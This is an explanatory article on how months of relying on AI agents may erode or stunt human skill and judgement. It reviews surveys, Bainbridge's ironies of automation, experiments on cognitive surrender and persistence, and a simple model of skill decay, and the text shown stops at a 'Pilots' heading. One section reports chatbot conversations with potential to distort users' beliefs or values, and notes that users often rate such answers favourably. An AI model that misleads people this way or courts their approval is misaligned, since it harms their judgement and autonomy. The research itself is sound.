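# How long-term reliance on AI agents changes human skill, professional judgement and learning

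## What can change in people who use AI agents for months or years

People rely on AI agents long-term when they let an AI system do part of their work every day for long enough that it might change them. For example, a software engineer might start each morning by describing a fault or a new feature to an AI agent. The agent reads the existing code, writes a change, runs the tests, and asks her permission before it installs anything or alters a shared system. She looks over the proposal, usually approves it, and moves on to the next request. After a year of this, she has delivered more software than in any earlier year.

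After a year of working with an AI agent, a software developer may have changed in several ways, or in no important way, and the software she delivered would look much the same in every case. She may still find faults by herself as quickly as she did at the start, or she may have become slower. She may read the agent's changes less closely and give way more often when its explanation conflicts with her own hunch. If some of the work was in a programming language new to her, she may have delivered a working product in it and still be unable to write the language herself. She may also have become a better judge of software design because she now sees so much more of it.

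A few terms recur in research on these questions. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps, so it takes actions as well as giving answers. The engineer's agent edits files and runs tests, whereas a chatbot would give her a suggestion to copy. *Reliance* means using the system's output or actions in place of one's own work or judgement. The engineer relies on the agent whenever she accepts a fix she has not worked out herself, which is often sensible. Reliance becomes *over-reliance* when the system is wrong or when she needs the skill herself. For example, she might approve a change that deletes customer records because the last two hundred changes were fine. *Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to an outside aid. It is a broader idea and much older than AI, and it includes writing a shopping list.

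*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, as when an engineer who used to trace memory faults by hand no longer can. *Failure to form a skill*, which some medical authors call never-skilling, describes a new graduate who never learned to trace these faults because the agent always did it. An employer might not be able to tell these two people apart, since neither can do the job alone. Researchers have to distinguish them because only the engineer has an earlier, higher level of skill to compare against.

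### Performance with the agent and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does with AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that most of the apparent disagreement about AI and skills comes from using evidence about one to answer questions about the other.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction, between performance and learning, long before there were AI systems. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on memory and movement. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and learning as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember the material later and use it in new situations. Either can occur without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats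 learned a maze before their performance showed it. One group explored the maze for ten days with no food at the end, and made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the experimenters put food there on the eleventh day, the group's errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start.

The case that matters more for AI use is when people perform better during practice but learn less. Practising one thing in a single block usually produces better performance during the session than spreading the same practice out, but people usually retain less of it. Some training conditions that produce the most errors also produce the most learning. Learners tend to miss this. Bjork (1999) warned that their own performance during training can mislead them, and a later review describes learners who go on to prefer the worse method.

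That is a reason to treat self-reports with care. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a report for the polling firm Gallup, Kemp (2026) writes that most frequent users say their mental effort has not changed since they began using AI at work. They may well be right, but they are describing how the work feels, and someone whose unassisted skill had slipped could give the same answer. The older experiments show that good results during a period of work are weak evidence of learning, but they did not involve AI, so they do not show whether working with an agent prevents learning.

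To find out, someone has to take the tool away. A *removal test* measures unassisted performance after a period of AI use and compares it with an earlier baseline or with a control group. In Fan's notation, K₀ is a person's unassisted capability at the start, K₁ is the same capability after the period of use, and the quantity of interest is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Fan uses Y for the immediate output, such as the finished code. Y can rise whether ΔK is positive, zero or negative. K₁ should cover more than performance on familiar exercises, because Fan's definition includes retention over time and transfer to unfamiliar problems.

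Some invented numbers show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the engineer, working alone, finds 70 of 100 planted faults in January and 64 in December, so ΔK is −6. Over the same year, similar colleagues who worked without an agent went from 70 to 68. The agent then accounts for about four of her six lost points. Now suppose a trainee rises from 20 to 35 with an agent, while comparable trainees without one rise from 20 to 50. The trainee has improved on their own baseline, but the agent has reduced the gain by 15 points. A baseline can reveal deskilling, but a failure to form a skill may not show up without a control group. Studies of colonoscopy have applied a version of the test to experienced doctors.

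### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known reason to expect a loss comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses people who run automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers who think of the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

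Taking over manual control of an automated process requires skill. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than an ordinary shift does.

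People most easily retrieve knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this experience. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have that time. Even monitoring is a problem, because operators must judge whether the computer is doing the job well, although the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

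Automation leaves people the rare hard cases but takes away the routine work that kept them able to handle such cases. The damage can take a generation to appear, because former manual operators supervise the first automated plants using skills they learned earlier, which their successors will not have. Reliable systems make the problem worse, since operators get less practice than they would if alarms were frequent. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in human training.

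This suggests that an AI agent that fails every day keeps its user in practice, and that a better agent would do so less. The argument depends on some hard cases still reaching a person. If agents came to handle those too, the loss of skill would matter less for the quality of the work, though it might still matter a great deal to the person who lost it.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on studies of plant operators. It doesn't measure how fast a skill fades, and it mentions only "some concern" about later generations. It gives a hypothesis with a clear mechanism for people who work with agents, and the removal test is the way to check it.

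### What is new about agents

People have handed mental work to machines before. A calculator does arithmetic reliably, but the person still decides what to calculate. A search engine finds documents that the person must then read and weigh. Chatbots let people hand over writing and reasoning too, but a basic chatbot returns one output per request, and the person takes the next step. An agent can take several steps in a row on its own.

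In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how agents add oversight to the user's job. Users still pursue their own goals, but they must also grant permissions, check results and try to foresee side effects, while the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can properly review them. Judging a single approval request well requires an expert's grasp of the task, the agent's plan and its actions so far, yet users face a stream of these requests and may stop reading them closely. Applying Bainbridge's irony, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that extended use weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that people new to a task may never build them. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, so its conclusions about agents are partly inference.

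Fan points out that earlier technologies automated the simpler kinds of mental work, and schools adapted by teaching the harder kinds. Learners can now hand over much of the harder kind as well. Fan cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of 574,740 student conversations with its assistant, in which students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). The analysis covers chats rather than work done by agents, and it does not measure what students failed to learn. Still, it is less reassuring to say that people who lose long division will move on to algebra when the same system also does the algebra.

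One reply is that delegating and approving are themselves the new skill. Stack Overflow runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents". This view has some merit, but many managers did the work before they managed it, which again raises Bainbridge's question about the next generation.

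### How many people use agents

Good figures on agents come mainly from software development. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) are surveys about agents at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey of US employees about AI of any kind, and Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) is a survey of the general public about chatbots.

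| Survey | Who answered, and when in 2026 | What they use | Daily | At least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | More than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, May–July | Coding agents at work | 68% | 90% |
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 developers and other professionals, April | AI agents at work | 37% | 50% |
| Gallup | US employees, August | Any AI at work | 16% | 32% (a few times a week or more) |
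| Pew Research Center | US adults, February | Chatbots | 24% | not given |

JetBrains sells coding agents, so its figure calls for some caution, but the gap between the top two rows probably has more to do with who answered. JetBrains counted only people who program for a living, while Stack Overflow's April sample included executives, academic researchers and students. For the workforce as a whole, Gallup's 16% is best read as a rough ceiling on daily agent use, because it also counts people who only ask a chatbot to tidy an email. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that, among US workers who use AI at all, 51% use it for writing and editing and 16% for automation.

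Hours of use are just as uneven. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), about a third of respondents who use AI daily spend four or more hours a day with it. Generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all US work hours in May 2026, according to the national tracker cited in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (2026). If heavy use changes people, the change should appear among programmers first.

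Daily use of AI agents is very recent. In Stack Overflow's surveys, 14% of respondents used agents daily in 2025 and 37% did in April 2026. The samples differ, but a large share of the daily users must have been using them daily for about a year or less. Almost nobody has worked with agents every day for five years, so evidence about such long periods has to come from older forms of automation.

The engineer's routine of approving each step appears to be common. In the April survey, 63% of respondents rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself, and 60% block it from making unapproved system changes. In Stack Overflow's main survey, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, the most common answer, and only 7% trusted it for important decisions at work. Verifying code takes much of the knowledge that writing it does, so the safeguard these users count on depends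 on a skill that may be fading.

### Three groups to keep apart

People who already have a skill risk deskilling, or losing some of that skill. They have a past level to measure against and may have years of practice to draw on. In Stack Overflow's main survey, two-thirds of the developers who build software with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, where they could lose existing skills.

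Junior engineers and doctors in training, like others who learn on the job, build their skills largely by doing tasks that their employer wants done anyway. When an agent does those tasks instead, these trainees lose the practice, even if nobody decided that they should.

For students and children, the finished task has little value in itself. A teacher assigns an essay so that pupils learn by writing it. Younger children are also still developing abilities that later study depends on, such as reading, so results from university students may not apply to them.

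The same person can belong to more than one group. Fan treats having a skill and forming one as positions a person holds in a particular field at a particular time. An engineer can be an expert in her usual programming language and a beginner in a new one. The evidence covers these positions unevenly. Records of everyday AI use come mostly from skilled workers and don't show how well they perform without AI. Controlled experiments do measure unassisted performance, but mostly in students and novices, and with about a thousand participants at most. A fall in school pupils' test scores doesn't establish whether surgeons with twenty years of practice would also lose skill.

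## How reliance grows and willingness to work unaided falls

An engineer who works with a coding agent usually comes to rely on it more through small steps, most of them sensible, and each step can make the next one easier. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly with chatbots and in single short sessions. Each of the main studies covers one part, and none follows the same people through the whole process.

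### The loop, one step at a time

The loop starts with success. In her first week the engineer reads every line the agent writes and finds almost nothing wrong. A simple sum shows why she might then read less. Checking a change is worth her time when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, L is the time she would lose by missing it, and c is the time a check takes. Suppose one change in ten has a fault that would cost her five hours, and a proper check takes twenty minutes. Checking then saves her thirty minutes on average, so it pays. If a better agent makes such a fault only once in fifty changes, checking saves six minutes and still takes twenty. She should check less, and there is nothing lazy about that.

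But she has to estimate p herself, and she finds faults mainly by looking for them. A fault she misses looks like a success until it causes trouble, which may be months later. So when she checks less, the agent can seem more reliable than it is.

Checking also starts to take more effort. If she only skimmed last month's changes, she no longer knows the code well and needs longer to understand the next change. Even a check that takes as long as before may feel slow when the agent finishes in seconds.

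In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest that when AI routinely completes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, and this expectation shifts a little further with each task they hand over. Unaided work then feels like more effort. They also suggest that people who seldom struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are proposed explanations. Liu and colleagues report how many problems people solved and skipped, not how hard the work felt.

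Reliance grows further when an engineer gets stuck and turns back to the agent. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports software engineering students' own accounts of this. Two students who got stuck turned to AI even more, without changing how they used it or repairing their own understanding. This worked for one of them because a new model explained concisely what was wrong, but the student still could not have worked it out alone. In another case, a student had used AI for parts of a project that were entirely new to them, and it began changing so many things at once that they could not tell whether it was on the right track.

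Some of the students felt ashamed of relying on AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* interprets this shame as leaving them with less reason to break the habit. The evidence comes from students' own accounts, which show that the loop can happen but not how often it does.

### Accepting answers without checking them

The loop does the most damage if people accept wrong answers they could have caught. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this by controlling when the AI was wrong. They gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

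Some participants worked alone, while others could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident (77 out of 100, against 65 for people working alone), and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest. They do not seem to have noticed the errors, so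 the errors gave them no reason to rely on the chatbot less.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They use "cognitive offloading" more narrowly than usual, for people who hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time.

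These rates of following wrong advice probably overstate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people are already tempted to give, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who "followed" the faulty chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the bad advice did.

In the second experiment, some participants had thirty seconds for each puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut the share of puzzles they solved despite wrong advice from 20.4% to 12.1%. An engineer with a queue of approval requests may be closer to the participants with a time limit than to those without one.

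In the third experiment, one group earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback, and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so it isn't clear which of them helped. If it was the feedback, people who work with agents may not get the same benefit, because a fault in real software may not appear for weeks.

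People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. That fits the first step of the loop, but it doesn't show that success built their trust, because they answered the trust questions after the puzzles and took part only once. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust would grow or shrink with repeated use.

### Giving up sooner when the AI is gone

Liu and colleagues tested whether people who have had an AI's help are less able or willing to carry on without it, which is a later part of the loop. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

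In Experiment 1, 354 people were given fifteen fraction problems, ranging from one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. A randomly assigned group had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first twelve. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants knew from the instructions that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

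Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right. Since a wrong guess wouldn't lower their pay, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. Skipping was also the fastest way to finish a paid task, so it may partly measure how eager people were to finish.

While they had the AI, participants solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, the AI group solved fewer than the control group (57% against 74%) and skipped more (20% against 11%).

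Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in Experiment 1. They wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Because the control group lost many of its weakest members, it would probably have scored higher than the AI group at the end even if using the AI had done no harm.

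Experiment 2, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them. The two groups now lost similar shares, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also had a sidebar this time. It showed worked solutions that both groups had already seen, and it disappeared when the AI did. Experiment 3 used the same design with 201 people and reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The effect size d in the table is the gap in solve rates, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

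| Experiment | People analysed | Solved at the end, AI group and control | Effect size (d) | Skipped at the end, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 and 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.20 and 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 and 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.10 and 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading, with a pretest | 168 | 0.76 and 0.89 | −0.42 | 0.08 and 0.01 |

After the flaw was fixed, the effect on fractions shrank by more than half. Both fraction experiments ended with the same three problems, which makes the change easier to interpret. The control group's score rose only from 0.74 to 0.77, while the AI group's rose from 0.57 to 0.71. This pattern would fit if much of the original gap came from weak participants who had passed the first filter with the AI's help. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from −0.36 to −0.03, so the data fit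 anything from a modest effect to almost none.

Even the smaller gap has more than one possible explanation. The control group had just worked through eleven problems by hand, and one of the three final problems repeated one of those. The AI group may have missed some useful practice without becoming worse at anything. Liu and colleagues also encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while they encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Some people in the AI group may therefore not have had pen and paper ready when the AI sidebar disappeared.

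Missed practice is a weaker explanation for the reading result, because the five multiple-choice questions before the final three are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. A drop in effort seems more plausible. The AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group 1%, so skipping could account for about half of the difference in solve rates. Liu and colleagues counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. However, Experiment 3 is small and needs a larger replication like the one Experiment 1 got.

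### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. On the final problems, those who got answers solved 65%, those who asked for hints 76%, and those who did not use it 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who got answers also skipped the most problems (13%).

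The study doesn't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe, because participants chose which to ask for. Somebody who cares less about the task, or finds fractions unpleasant, is more likely to ask for the answer and also more likely to skip a problem later. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it measured little about skill and even less about patience.

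The results of the people who ignored the AI are the clearest sign that participants' choices affected the comparison. They worked unaided, as the control group did, yet solved 89% of the final problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to explain that gap, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. If the best participants chose to ignore the AI, fewer of them were left among those who used it. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

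### Why fifteen minutes is too short

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the AI away, at the end of a session that lasted about 15 minutes. The experiments can show that recent AI help changed what people did next, but not how long the change lasts. The drop in persistence might be a brief effect of readjusting to work without help. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the tool, and annoyance usually passes.

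It is also unclear whether the effect grows with every session, as the loop predicts, or fades as people get used to switching between working with AI and working alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't settle this. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to paid online volunteers, but the trial was much shorter than a working year. To show a lasting effect, a study would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for weeks or months, then test them without it days after they last had it.

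### Evidence from weeks and months of use

One randomised study did last for weeks, although it measured feelings and not skills. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voices with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice.

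People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, with more compulsive or otherwise problematic use, and they socialised less with other people. These differences remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for scores at the start of the study. But they randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk. Someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons might well have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what four weeks of use did compared with none.

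Heavy use was more strongly associated with emotional dependence when people discussed non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, than when they could talk about anything. This is the closest result to AI use at work, and it means dependence may not require intimate conversation. However, the questionnaire measured distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, not an inability to do a task alone.

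Daily use stayed roughly level over the four weeks, at an average of 5.3 minutes. It should have climbed if reliance always leads to more reliance. This is only weak evidence against such a loop, because most people seem to have stopped after about the five minutes the study required. They had no job to finish, so the chatbot had little chance to save them effort.

Records of ordinary use avoid that problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for *disempowerment potential*, meaning its potential to leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values.

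Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

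They also rated "reliance and dependency" on a scale from mild, where a person checks with the AI out of habit or feels uncomfortable without it, to severe, where the person cannot get through the day without it. Conversations with more signs of dependency also had more disempowerment potential. The analysis looked at each conversation on its own, so it doesn't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

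About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software development. The low rate for software should not reassure the engineer much, because Sharma and colleagues first screened out conversations with negligible relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and their definition leaves out most losses of skill. If she forgot how to trace a memory fault but still got accurate information and acted on her own values, her conversations would count as harmless.

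Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may also have changed. Users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A person may like an answer because it spares them a hard decision, and may later regret the result or never notice it. Immediate approval is therefore a poor sign that reliance is healthy, which matters more when companies use such ratings to train their models.

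In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by what had failed between people and AI agents, a term they use broadly enough to include companion chatbots. In 54 incidents, about 8%, users had become dependent on the system for emotional support, for judgement, or for tasks they used to manage themselves. The system had little autonomy in 49 of these, most of which concerned emotional attachment to a chatbot. Only 5 involved a system that did much of the work by itself.

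One of those five is a clear example of checking that fades. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a lorry crossing the road. He had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Wang and colleagues describe this as a habit that formed while the system kept performing as expected. Nobody measured how closely he had watched the road in his first week, so their account is a reasonable inference from his history.

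Dependence on autonomous agents could be common even though the databases contain only five cases of it. The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, and people are far more likely to report a death or a deleted database than an engineer who has slowly stopped reading code. If she approved a change that deleted data, the record would probably describe the deletion and leave out the months in which she checked less and less. Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how common each failure is.

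### When relying more is reasonable

A simpler reading of much of this evidence is that people rely more on systems that have proved reliable, just as they stop double-checking a good colleague. Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to an AI "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where the system outperforms the person.

Their own figures support this more than the word "surrender" suggests. If the chatbot is right with probability q, and people go on using it in the same way, they will solve about

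71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

per cent of the puzzles. That is more than the 45.8% they solve alone whenever q is above about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have left them better off on average, at about 51%. Someone who relied on a far more accurate system without much checking could do very well.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out this reading by making the advice almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They picked details that rarely appear in online text and a model that got them wrong almost every time.

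In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. When correct answers earned ten cents and wrong ones lost ten cents, people consulted the AI somewhat less often and answered more questions correctly, but those with AI still hardly ever declined to answer. The effect also persisted when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

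Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. Chatbots had probably given many of them good answers on other subjects, and they had little reason to expect poor answers about film costumes. Following the AI could have been reasonable, even though its advice turned out to be poor. The experiments do show that people can be misled when they carry their trust over to a kind of question where the AI is weak. People also asked for less advice once money was at stake, so some may have had doubts that they would not otherwise have acted on.

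A high level of reliance doesn't by itself show whether people are relying on AI well. It also matters whether they rely on it selectively. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants followed correct advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With financial incentives and feedback, the gap was about 34 points. An engineer who skims a change to a button's colour but reads a database deletion line by line is checking more carefully where a mistake would do more harm. If she skims both, she is using the agent's good record on small changes as an excuse not to check the dangerous ones.

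Another sign is how reliance responds when the agent's reliability changes. Reasonable reliance should level off if the agent stops improving and fall if the company switches to a worse one. Under the loop, reliance should keep growing even when the agent is no better than before, because checking and working alone feel like more effort each month. A company could test this by planting a few serious faults in the agent's proposed changes at the start and end of the year and counting how many its engineers catch. If they check fewer trivial changes but still catch the planted faults, they have probably just become more efficient.

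It also matters whether people still need the skill they have stopped using. Sharma and colleagues do not think a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS has lost power over their life. The engineer's case is different because her job still includes deciding whether the agent's code is safe to install. If she can't read that code without the agent explaining it, she can't do this part of her job, even if each step towards that point was reasonable.

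The inequality at the start of the loop, p × L > c, leaves out the value of the practice an engineer gets from checking. It compares only the time a check takes with the time a missed fault would waste. One day's practice is worth very little, so skipping it will look right almost every time. Over a thousand days, the lost practice could matter a lot or very little, depending on how fast the skill fades without use.

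## How lost practice becomes lost skill

What a thousand days of missed practice costs an engineer depends on how quickly practice builds her skill and how quickly disuse drains it. A simple model makes the question easier to think about. Let S be her unassisted skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete mastery), and let p now stand for the share of tasks she still does herself. Each month,

S(next month) = S + g·p·(1 − S) − d·(1 − p)·S.

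The middle term is the skill she gains from practice. It shrinks as S approaches 1, because an expert has less left to learn. The last term is the skill she loses through disuse, which depends on how many tasks she hands over and how much skill she has. The rates g and d set how fast she learns and forgets.

If p stays the same for long enough, gain and loss cancel out and her skill stops changing. Setting g·p·(1 − S) equal to d·(1 − p)·S and solving for S gives the resting level:

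S* = g·p / (g·p + d·(1 − p)).

This formula doesn't include her starting skill, so an expert and a beginner who hand over the same share of their work eventually reach the same level, the expert by losing skill and the beginner by gaining it. Each month, the distance to that level shrinks by the fraction g·p + d·(1 − p).

### A worked example

The rates in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose g is 0.10 a month and d is 0.02 a month. Someone who hands over nine tasks in ten (p = 0.1) then has a resting level of 0.01 / 0.028, or about 0.36. Each month, their skill moves 2.8% of the remaining distance towards that level.

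| Person | Start | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who does a tenth of the work | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Expert who does all of it | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Novice who does a tenth of the work | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Novice who does all of it | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

After a year, the expert who delegates scores 0.23 lower than the expert who kept doing her own work. The novice who delegates scores 0.57 lower than the novice who did everything, so the loss from delegating is more than twice as large for the novice. The delegating novice's score still rose slightly, so this loss would show only in comparison with a control group.

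The expert's loss is slow to show. She drops by about 0.015 in the first month, probably less than her results would vary between a good day and a bad one.

These results depend heavily on d. There would be little to worry about if her skill faded ten times more slowly, because doing the same tenth of the work would keep it at about 0.85 indefinitely.

The model assumes that people relearn a forgotten skill no faster than they first learned it, so the expert who has fallen to 0.74 needs about nine months of doing all the work to get back to 0.90. In practice, relearning is usually faster. The model also holds p constant, although reliance may grow over time.

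It also assumes that people learn nothing from a task they hand over, which is sometimes wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant went down, still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. The paper also cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves the player to do the thinking, so p stays high. An engineer who delegates may also get better at specifying work or judging designs while her ability to trace a fault declines, and a single S can't represent both changes.

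### A simulation with similar rules

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, included some of these complications in a simulation of 1,000 workers with six skills each. Learning gains are again proportional to 1 − S, but workers also learn from tasks they do with AI, at about a fiftieth of the rate for tasks they do alone. Using AI also makes a worker more likely to use it again.

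The simulation was meant to try out four measures of how people and AI work together. Q_H is the person's score alone, Q_A the AI's score alone and Q_HA their score together:

- The Cognitive Amplification Index is (Q_HA − the better of Q_H and Q_A) / the better of Q_H and Q_A.
- The Dependency Ratio is Q_A / Q_HA.
- The Human Reliance Index is 1 minus the Dependency Ratio.
- The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is the change in Q_H between two tests without AI, divided by the time between them.

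In their example, an operator alone diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 92%. This gives an amplification index of 0.15 and a dependency ratio of 0.87. The dependency ratio is less informative than its name suggests because it leaves out the operator's accuracy alone (Q_H), so it would still be 0.87 if the operator could diagnose 90% of faults unaided. The drift rate, which amounts to Fan's ΔK divided by time, is the measure relevant to lost skill.

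In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, workers who always used AI kept very little skill and performed exactly as well as the AI. In one of the three main set-ups, those who never used it kept the most skill but scored about 27% below the AI, while those who used it half the time scored about 3% below. No group beat the better of human and AI, even with forgetting switched off. This was unavoidable because every task done with AI received the AI's score. When Di Santi and Florida let a worker's own skill add to the assisted result, 46% of 1,215 runs beat the better of human and AI, but none did when the AI was 90% reliable.

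The drift rate was close to zero in all three groups, including the one that had lost nearly all its skill. Di Santi and Florida averaged their measures over the last part of each run, when skills had probably stopped falling. The simple model also stops changing once S reaches its resting level. A company that first tested its engineers at that point would find steady scores and might conclude that they had lost no skill.

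Di Santi and Florida say their results are not estimates of how fast people lose skills. Older automation, which people have used for decades, is the best place to look for such estimates.

### Pilots

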